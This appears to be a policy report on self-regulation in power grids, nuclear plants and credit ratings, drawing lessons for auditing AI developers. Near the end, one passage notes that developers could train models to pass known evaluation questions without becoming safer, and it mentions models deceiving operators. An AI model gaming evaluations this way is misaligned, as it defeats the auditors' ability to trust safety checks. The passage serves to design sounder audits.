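In early February 2011, severe cold in Texas and the Southwest froze pipes and instruments at power plants. Operators cut power to customers in rotation to keep the grid running, and more than four million lost power at some point. FERC and NERC staff investigated together and recommended in August 2011 that owners protect their plants against freezing. They noted that many of the same plants had failed in a similar freeze in 1989, after which Texas regulators had also recommended protection without requiring it.

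NERC started work on a binding standard, then stopped. In 2013 one of its advisory committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority, reasoning that the 2011 freeze had only isolated effects and that NERC's guidelines dealt with the problem. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". FERC could have ordered a standard itself but did not.

NERC issued more guidance and ran training after another cold spell in 2014, but began a standards project only after a third cold spell in 2018. By 2019, one in three generator owners and operators in one survey still had no winter protection. This doesn't meet the Carpenter-Moss test for capture, because there is no evidence that companies lobbied the committee to downgrade the risk. A few quiet winters are enough to explain the mistake. But issuing guidance instead of a standard spared plant owners an expense, so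 they had little reason to question the ranking.

### Texas in February 2021

Winter Storm Uri reached Texas in mid-February 2021. Texas runs its own grid, largely outside FERC's control, but the 2005 Act's reliability standards apply there too. As plants failed in the early hours of 15 February, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, for more than four minutes. Had it stayed that low for nine minutes, many more plants would have disconnected automatically to avoid damage, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. Operators prevented this by cutting off customers. The cuts across Texas and neighbouring states reached 23,418 megawatts, the largest deliberate cut in American history, according to Power Magazine.

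The joint FERC-NERC inquiry reported in November 2021 that 1,045 generating units had failed, run below capacity or been unable to start. Frozen equipment caused about 44 per cent of these problems and fuel shortages about 31 per cent. In 81 per cent of the failures from freezing, the temperature was above the minimum the owner said the unit could withstand. Most of the fuel shortages involved natural gas. Wells and processing plants froze, and some lost power when operators cut off the lines that supplied them. In testimony on power plant failures, Goggin (2026) attributed 55 per cent of the unplanned outages during the storm to gas plants.

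Texas officially counted 246 deaths, mostly from hypothermia, while other estimates reach about 700. Energy Central, a trade forum, estimated the damage at $195 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the state's losses at between $80 billion and $130 billion.

Most of this fell on people who had no say in how the plants were built or protected. Texas regulators held the wholesale price of electricity at $9,000 a megawatt-hour for days, several hundred times its usual level, to attract more supply. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that bought power for rural customers, went bankrupt with a bill of about $2 billion. The state arranged $3.5 billion in bonds to cover gas utilities' fuel costs, and the utilities' customers are repaying the bonds through their bills.

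Some companies that failed to deliver lost money. Vistra, a large generator, lost more than $1 billion, partly because it had to buy expensive replacement power, while the pipeline company Energy Transfer gained about $2.4 billion. Owners of vulnerable plants already had a financial reason to protect them, but it wasn't enough. They also had little to fear from the courts. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state's grid operator was immune from lawsuits, and an appeals court held that generators owed no duty to the households that lost power.

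### The mandatory cold-weather standards

NERC sent FERC its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, four months after the storm. The standards, which took effect in 2023, required plant owners to have a winter plan, inspect their equipment every year and train staff. A second standard, EOP-012, went further by requiring owners to have plants that could run in extreme cold or a plan to fix those that couldn't.

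The original version of EOP-012 set the temperature for each plant at the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly winter readings since 2000. December to February has about 2,160 hours, so an average winter has about four hours colder than that. Over 25 winters those hours add up to about 108, and one severe storm can account for a large share of them. The standard therefore covers ordinary severe cold well and the very worst hours less well. Still, so many plants failed in 2021 at temperatures above their own stated limits that even this threshold would probably have covered many of those failures.

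FERC approved the standard in February 2023 but demanded changes. Owners of existing plants had five years to install protection, which FERC thought was too long. They could also exempt themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and plans to fix a vulnerable plant had no deadline. FERC told NERC to write objective criteria for exemptions and have someone review the exemptions. It refused to consider how owners would recover their costs, saying that question belonged in other proceedings.

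FERC approved a second version in June 2024 and again ordered improvements. Industry voters then rejected two drafts of the third, so in January 2025 NERC's trustees invoked Section 321, according to T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025). That section, which the industry had fought in 2010, let the trustees adopt a text in April without a successful ballot. FERC approved it in September, and it took effect on 1 October 2025, more than fourteen years after the 2011 freeze.

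NERC relaxes enforcement of the third version for a period, according to the *EOP-012 Update* from Texas RE, the regional enforcement body. NERC introduced such periods partly to make companies less inclined to vote down new standards for fear of penalties. FERC (2025) also ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to 2034, on whether the standard is working.

### What binding rules changed

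The clearest improvement is in preventing contact between trees and power lines, which set off the 2003 blackout. A binding standard now requires transmission owners to control vegetation near their lines, and NERC publishes statistics on failures to do so. No tree contact has caused a cascading blackout since the 2005 Act. The worst case, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and spread to only one neighbouring system. First and Faugust allow that this could be luck, but trees had contributed to several major blackouts in the decade before 2003. Trees grow into power lines every year, so inspectors can find and correct the problem long before it causes a disaster.

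Companies can also be fined for breaches now. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled a layer of protection without telling the control room, and a blackout followed. The company agreed to pay $25 million, whereas FirstEnergy had paid no fine under the voluntary rules. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, many of which might have stayed hidden before 2007. That count depends on how often companies report violations as well as how often they commit them, so it can't show whether compliance improved.

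Most penalties are small. To clear a backlog in 2009, NERC sent FERC 564 proposed penalties in one batch, of which 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totaled $91,000. NERC has since treated minor violations more lightly, and FERC has generally agreed. But FERC has repeatedly refused NERC's requests to stop publishing or reporting some of them, most recently in 2022, so it still sees even the small cases.

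The evidence from winter storms is encouraging but harder to interpret. NERC and Power Magazine give figures for storms up to 2025, and FERC reviewed those of early 2026.

| Storm | Main area | Generation out of service | Deliberate cuts to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 (Uri) | Texas and south-central states | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| December 2022 (Elliott) | Eastern states | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
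| January 2025 | Eastern states and Texas | 71,022 MW | None |
| Early 2026 (Fern and Gianna) | Eastern states and Texas | Similar to January 2025 | None |

A federal cold-weather standard was in force during the last two storms but not the first two. However, the storms differed in area and severity, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Texas also passed a law in 2021 requiring plants to prepare for winter or face state fines, and *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports that the state got through that storm without an emergency alert. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) credits power transfers between regions as well as better preparation. Mandatory standards probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

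The grid also has weaknesses that winter protection at power plants doesn't fix. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy unavailable from coal and gas plants increased in 2025. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said the storms of early 2026 had brought the system "close to the edge". *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC warned of shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England the following winter if extreme weather strains pipelines and transmission lines. NERC can require a gas-fired plant to protect its own pipes, but it has no authority over the wells and pipelines that supply the gas.

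## Peer inspection of US nuclear plants

American power companies ran the grid for decades on voluntary standards that nobody enforced. In 1979 the industry set up a far stricter system for its nuclear plants, though no law required it. That system is the strongest case for letting an industry police itself.

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a combination of equipment faults, poor design and operators' mistakes. The presidential commission that investigated asked for strict federal rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

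The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, writes the binding rules and checks that plants obey them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal powers. It writes performance objectives with the industry and grades plants against them. The objectives often go beyond what the law requires.

### How the inspections work

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data,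 two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing their report. They also watch the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. The report isn't a checklist, because INPO discourages box-ticking.

The utilities fund INPO through their dues, and its 2010 budget was $99 million. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect, which public agencies often struggle to do.

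INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. At the time of the oil spill commission's study, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a dinner with other guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

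The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual insurer, covers damage to the plant itself, decontamination and lost output. It can see INPO's grades and charges well-graded plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none had tried. INPO can also suspend a member, though INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says it had never needed to.

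### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why chief executives in the US nuclear industry let competitors' staff search their plants for faults, which executives don't usually do. An accident at any one plant would turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each operator had a stake in how the others behaved. This fear was realistic, since Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, and nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for years after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

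In 2007 all 14 of INPO's directors were utility chief executives or presidents, and its council of outsiders could only advise. Judged by its board alone, INPO looks more open to capture than FINRA's predecessor ever was. But its members had different interests, because a nuclear operator loses when another operator is careless, whereas a Nasdaq dealer gained when other dealers kept their spreads wide.

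Fear of a shared bad reputation can also lead companies to hide information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

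INPO also does not lobby, unlike the American Petroleum Institute, which writes safety standards for oil drilling and is the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the petroleum institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could meet. The government had adopted many of those standards as regulations. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies drilled in both.

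### Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the company's board, and Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors reported declining standards at the plant in December 1984 and gave it a 5 a year later. They returned early, in October 1986, found some improvement and gave it a 4. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but the company did not fix the problem. Operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

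The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the NRC received a report of sleeping operators on 24 March 1987 and ordered Peach Bottom to shut down a week later. Pate's letter, written at the time, says six General Electric engineers prompted the order. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to the company without success. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the order, but Pate had no reason to play down INPO's part, so his version is probably right. The commission also said that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. Yet Peach Bottom's operators were mishandling control rods during a start-up in March 1986, three months after the inspection that earned the plant its first 5.

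INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. A panel of industry advisers assembled by INPO objected that the company's managers would not admit their responsibility, and the NRC also refused to accept that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. In September 1987 INPO graded the plant 5 again. In January 1988 Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

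The company also paid a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The NRC let the plant restart two years after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric could disregard INPO's private warnings for more than two years, but only while it had permission to operate.

### How much safer the plants became

By INPO's figures, the median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, 1.2 in 1990 and none in 2006. The median capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant produces, rose from 63 per cent in 1980 to about 90 per cent in 2006. Workers' collective radiation dose and accident rate fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports clear evidence of further improvement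 since 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US operator joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC also reformed its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the safety culture to the protest movements that forced regulators and companies to take safety seriously. Owners had commercial reasons to improve too, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The closest thing to a measurement is a 1998 MIT study, described in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), which modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time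 at full output.

The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if plants were dangerous enough to cause one such accident on average over that time, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The falling number of unplanned shutdowns is better evidence, because shutdowns used to happen several times a year at every plant, which gave inspectors many small failures to learn from.

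### Davis-Besse and the secret grades

Some dangers don't cause small failures before a major one. The NRC announced that on 5 March 2002 workers had found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, whose lines would set off the 2003 blackout. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

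*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry judged serious corrosion unlikely because somebody would notice a leak first, and that the NRC agreed. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force later concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency, the plant's owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. INPO had been inspecting the plant regularly, and passing on such experience was one of its main jobs.

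INPO called Davis-Besse a defining moment. It sent every plant recommendations, started reviews of this kind of corrosion in 2003, and made safety culture part of its inspection criteria in 2005. But because the grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether INPO's own inspections missed the warning signs or INPO saw them and failed to get the owner to act.

The case for secrecy is that people speak more freely to inspectors when their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Members agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage and try to keep its documents out of court. INPO still meets the NRC four times a year, tells it about serious problems at particular plants and encourages utilities to let the NRC read their reports on site.

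Nobody outside the industry can check whether INPO grades some owners too kindly. By contrast, two academics were able to expose the Nasdaq dealers' avoidance of odd eighths because share prices were public. Secrecy also didn't make Philadelphia Electric's managers candid with INPO, since they at first refused to let it see their internal investigation.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs claims from people outside the plant. The plant owner's liability insurance pays first. If that runs out, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute to a pool, up to a fixed sum per reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps the industry's liability there, at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims would bear any further losses unless Congress voted to compensate them.

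The table uses round numbers close to the mid-2020s figures: $500 million of insurance per site, 100 reactors, and up to $150 million from each reactor.

| Harm to the public | Owner's insurance | Industry pool | Victims or taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | None |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $15 billion | $84.5 billion |

The smaller accident would cost owners $95 million for each reactor they have, even if they had nothing to do with it, which gives them a reason to watch one another. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that the Act made operators each other's insurers and that INPO exists because they finally realised this after Three Mile Island. Since the pool predated that accident, the shock to the industry's reputation must have mattered as well.

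The pool does little to reward careful owners, because it charges essentially the same whatever a plant's safety record. NEIL does vary its premiums with INPO's grades, but it insures the owner's property, not the neighbours'. The industry pays no claims above the cap, so a precaution that cut the harm from the worst accident from $100 billion to $50 billion would save the owners nothing in claims. Their remaining reason to pay for it is that either accident might end the industry.

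### The conditions INPO depends on

INPO has had so few members that all their chief executives can meet in one room. For much of its history, the members were regional monopolies that lost little by sharing what they knew. They believed one accident could ruin them all, and they needed a licence from a regulator that could shut them down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes the argument that self-regulation survives only under a constant threat of stricter public rules.

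Some of these conditions are now weakening. On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, will cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO's history suggests that this culture depends partly on the NRC. An NRC staff member told CNN that government inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

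New reactor companies are also entering the industry. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that INPO's methods brought the older plants. An accident at one of their reactors would still damage every utility in INPO. Insurers may push the newcomers to join, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

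## Credit ratings, and who pays the examiner

American utilities pay for INPO's inspections jointly, so a plant that gets a poor grade can't hire a more lenient inspector. A company that sells bonds can do something similar, because it chooses which credit rating agency will judge its debt and pays the agency's fee. The rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay, on a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, through BBB, the lowest "investment grade", down to junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest agencies, decide what each grade means and build the models that produce it. Over several decades American regulators wrote these private grades into binding rules.

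### How an opinion became a legal requirement

John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors. In 1936 the federal regulator of national banks told them to buy only securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. Rules that relied on ratings were later applied to stockbrokers, and *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021) uses the SEC's archives to trace how this happened.

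A broker has to hold enough capital to repay its customers if it fails. Regulators count risky holdings towards that capital at less than their full value, a deduction called a haircut. If the haircut is 5 per cent on safe bonds and 15 per cent on doubtful ones, a broker with $10 million of bonds can count $9.5 million if they are safe and $8.5 million if they are doubtful, so somebody has to judge which bonds are safe. The New York Stock Exchange had relied on ratings for this since 1939. The SEC set its own haircuts, but it exempted members of the main exchanges from its rule.

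Over a hundred brokers went under or merged in the late 1960s, and the SEC decided to write one capital rule for all of them. Its late 1972 draft did not mention ratings. Of the 151 letters the SEC received, 13 mentioned the rating agencies and nine asked it to require their ratings. One of the nine came from the NASD, FINRA's predecessor.

The SEC's staff had good reasons to hesitate. A division of Moody's had rated the short-term debt of the Penn Central railway "prime" until three weeks before the company went bankrupt in 1970. Between 1968 and 1970 the agencies had also started charging bond issuers, whereas before they had earned most of their income from investors. Some officials wanted to use market prices instead of ratings. Lee Pickard, who was in charge of the rule, said in September 1973 that requiring ratings would depart from the SEC's tradition of never commenting on a security.

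Two months later the SEC put ratings into its revised draft. The final rule of June 1975 relied on the ratings of at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", but it did not define the phrase or name any agency. In a 1976 letter to a Lehman Brothers company, the SEC explained that it meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

This doesn't look much like capture by the rating agencies. The requests that Smith and Wright describe came from brokers and their lawyers, many of whom already followed the New York exchange's rule. Smith and Wright think the SEC borrowed a labour-saving method from other regulators, and that a vague label also suited officials who wanted discretion. Nobody involved seems to have asked how the rule would affect competition among rating agencies.

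The SEC (1997) described the label's original purpose as narrow, but by then lawmakers and other regulators had copied it widely, including in a 1984 law on mortgage securities, 1988 rules on pension plans and state insurance regulation. About 150 rating agencies existed before the 2008 crisis, and the SEC recognised ten. It published no criteria for choosing them until Congress ordered it to in 2006.

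Bank capital rules made the grades especially valuable. Under American rules adopted in 2001, a bank needed $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million against $100 million of AAA securities backed by similar loans. The Senate's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that such rules pressured the agencies to give top ratings, because issuers needed those ratings to sell to regulated buyers.

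The rating agencies had little to fear from the courts or the SEC. A 1982 SEC rule exempted recognised agencies from the liability that accountants bear for their statements in a securities prospectus, and courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. The 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. FINRA has to file its rules with the SEC, which can reject them, but no one could reject a rating agency's definition of AAA.

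### What AAA meant on mortgage securities

A mortgage security pays investors from the payments on thousands of home loans. Its designers divide it into slices called tranches, and investors in the top tranche are paid first. If that tranche is 80 per cent of the deal, the loans can lose 20 per cent of their value before its owners lose anything. The agencies' models determined how large that cushion had to be for a AAA rating. Issuers wanted a small cushion so they could sell more of the deal as AAA debt, on which investors accept less interest. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with tranches of other securities or other debts in place of home loans.

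Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, said in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that the three big agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities like these. Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. AAA investments historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05 per cent, but by April 2010 the agencies had cut to junk 93 per cent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007.

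A bad forecast of house prices explains part of this. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of risky loans, and most people in finance didn't expect prices to fall nationwide. But a bad forecast would not explain why an agency departed from its own model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a top agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its main model allowed. Usual explanations, such as the manager's experience or insurance on the deal, did not account for the adjustments.

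In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that the agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84 per cent of the deals, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest where the model's AAA share was lowest. In the lowest fifth of deals, the agency raised the share from 42.6 per cent of the deal to 69.4 per cent, so the cushion fell from 57 per cent to 31 per cent. Where the model's share was already about 85 per cent, the agency changed almost nothing.

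The deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later, which suggests that human judgement did not improve on the model here. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had made no adjustments and had applied its stated default standard. They put the difference in value at about $94 million per deal. The fee for rating a CDO was at most $750,000, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). An issuer therefore stood to gain over a hundred times the fee from a generous rating, and it could take its next deal to another agency.

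The agencies' motives are harder to establish. An S&P analyst wrote that S&P could have released a new model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" its figures for risky mortgages to protect its market share. In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that required 40 per cent more protection for BBB subprime securities, but it did not retest the ones it had already rated. But when a Merrill Lynch banker linked a fee to help with a rating, Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of fees. The SEC had examined over two million emails by 2008, and Griffin and Tang note in a draft that the evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing emails.

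*Rating Shopping or Catering?* provides better evidence that competition mattered. Before the crisis, Moody's and S&P each raised ratings above its own model's results when the other agency used more lenient assumptions. CDO tranches rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than those with a single rating, though they should have been safer if issuers had merely shopped for the most lenient rating. The 1975 rule had called for two ratings, possibly to guard against inflated grades, but a second rating offers little protection when the issuer chooses both agencies.

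Issuer fees were only part of the problem. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that S&P kept ratings too high on securities it was only monitoring, even though its reputation gave it reason to be accurate, and attributes this to a lack of skill. This explanation underrates the pressure from issuers, since Levin's investigators found that downgrading old deals would have angered the same banks that brought new ones. The article is more persuasive about regulation. When a AAA rating lowers a bank's capital requirement, the bank buying the security also wants a high rating, so an agency paid by investors would face pressure to be generous too.

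### Who lost the money

The buyers lost most of it. By October 2008 Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar securities, and AIG, which had sold insurance on many of them, had written off $33.2 billion. Merrill Lynch, which created CDOs, lost $26.1 billion, so some of the firms that had obtained the generous ratings were ruined by the CDOs they kept. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had put $1.3 billion into three AAA-rated funds that collapsed. It sued and eventually recovered $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's.

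Other investors had less success against the agencies. In early 2007 UBS asked S&P and Moody's to rate a CDO, and an S&P analyst complained that the bank wasn't cooperating and that its deals were "likely not to perform". Both agencies rated the top four tranches AAA in April and downgraded them six months later. When a hedge fund sued, the court dropped the agencies from the case and told UBS to set aside $35 million.

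The government's own cases took years to settle. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and in 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in a similar settlement. Neither company admitted breaking the law. Together, the settlements equal a little over a third of the big three's 2007 revenue.

The wider losses are hard to attribute. The Senate subcommittee called the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 the most immediate cause of the financial crisis, while the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission named the collapse of the housing bubble. The Commission's account is more plausible, since the downgrades reflected mortgages that were already going unpaid. But the inflated ratings had made it easier to sell those mortgages to people who thought the investment was safe.

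### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and find other measures of credit risk. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from the 1975 capital rule. A broker can now apply the smaller haircut if it decides, under its own written procedures, that a bond carries only a minimal credit risk. The rating agencies lost their special status under this rule, but the broker now has a conflict of interest of its own because it grades its own holdings.

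Investors kept using ratings after their removal from federal rules. State insurance regulation and many private contracts still refer to them, and Smith and Wright put the big three's share of the market at about 85 per cent in 2021. Dodd-Frank also repealed the 1982 exemption from liability, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print ratings in prospectuses. SEC rules required prospectuses for securities backed by car loans and similar debts to include the rating, so sales of those securities stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not act against issuers that left the rating out, and it later made that relief indefinite.

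Neither change altered who hires the agency. Senator Al Franken proposed a board, supervised by the SEC and made up mostly of investors, that would assign an agency to produce the first rating of each complex security. The Senate passed his amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but the final Act only told the SEC to study the idea and decide whether to adopt it. Critics worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would take an assignment as an official endorsement. In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion, which took place the next year. The SEC has never set up the board.

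### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody knows how assigned ratings would have worked, but a randomised trial tested assignment in a different audit market. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, which changed this arrangement for half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

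The old system had plenty of safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its licence. But an audit cost about 24,000 rupees, while measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably took no readings. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but independent checks found that 59 per cent were over it.

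For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically within ten days.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

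At plants under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of plants within the legal limits barely changed. This is because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

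The researchers tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300. They can't say which of the four changes had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might have learned to collude over a longer period.

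### What carries over to other audits

Gujarat's auditors and the rating agencies could both lose clients by being honest. Certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not solve this problem in Gujarat. The changes that worked removed auditors' reason to please the plants and gave them some reason to expect checks on their work. A scheme for auditing AI developers could copy much of this. The leading AI companies now choose their own outside assessors, but a public body or a joint fund could instead pay the auditors and assign them to companies.

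Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, though. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year, but very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them depend on the developers for access. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. An auditor would need that time at an AI company, but a long assignment also gives the auditor and the company time to grow close.

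Spot checks would also work less well for AI, because each company releases few major models. An auditor who files false readings for ten plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check. At the same rate, a company that releases two major models a year would have a 64 per cent chance of escaping every check that year, so somebody would have to check every important release.

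The larger difference is in what the second examiner can measure. In Gujarat a college could take a sample from the same pipe ten days later and compare the numbers. An outsider with access can check parts of an AI audit in a similar way, by rerunning a published test on the same version of a model or reading the logs to see whether the company ran the tests it reported. But there is no agreed measurement for checking a judgement that a new model could not help someone build a biological weapon, or would not deceive its operators. Two honest experts may disagree, and it may take years or a disaster to find out if one of them is wrong. This is closer to rating a CDO in 2006, when the data on the new loans didn't exist yet.

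AI companies may also know the test in advance, as the banks that designed CDOs did. The agencies gave those banks free access to their rating software, so a bank could adjust a deal until it just passed. A developer that knows exactly which questions an evaluator will ask can train a model to answer them well without making it safer in other ways. Back-checkers could vary the questions and keep them secret, which would catch this kind of preparation even when nobody can measure the danger directly.

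Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to apply to AI. The Gujarat formula worked because the researchers had a trusted reading to score each auditor against, usually within weeks. If a fund paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second evaluator, they might learn to make the same mistakes. The fund could still pay them for findings that someone can verify, such as a flaw that the developer then reproduces.

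## AI labs' safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

Rating agencies decided for themselves what AAA meant, and regulators then wrote the grade into binding rules. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have given AI companies' safety frameworks a similar role. They require the largest developers to write and publish a framework, and they can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework, but no official has to approve it.

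### Inside a safety framework

For each dangerous ability, a safety framework sets the threshold at which the company has to act. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give real help to a novice trying to make a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert make a dangerous new one.

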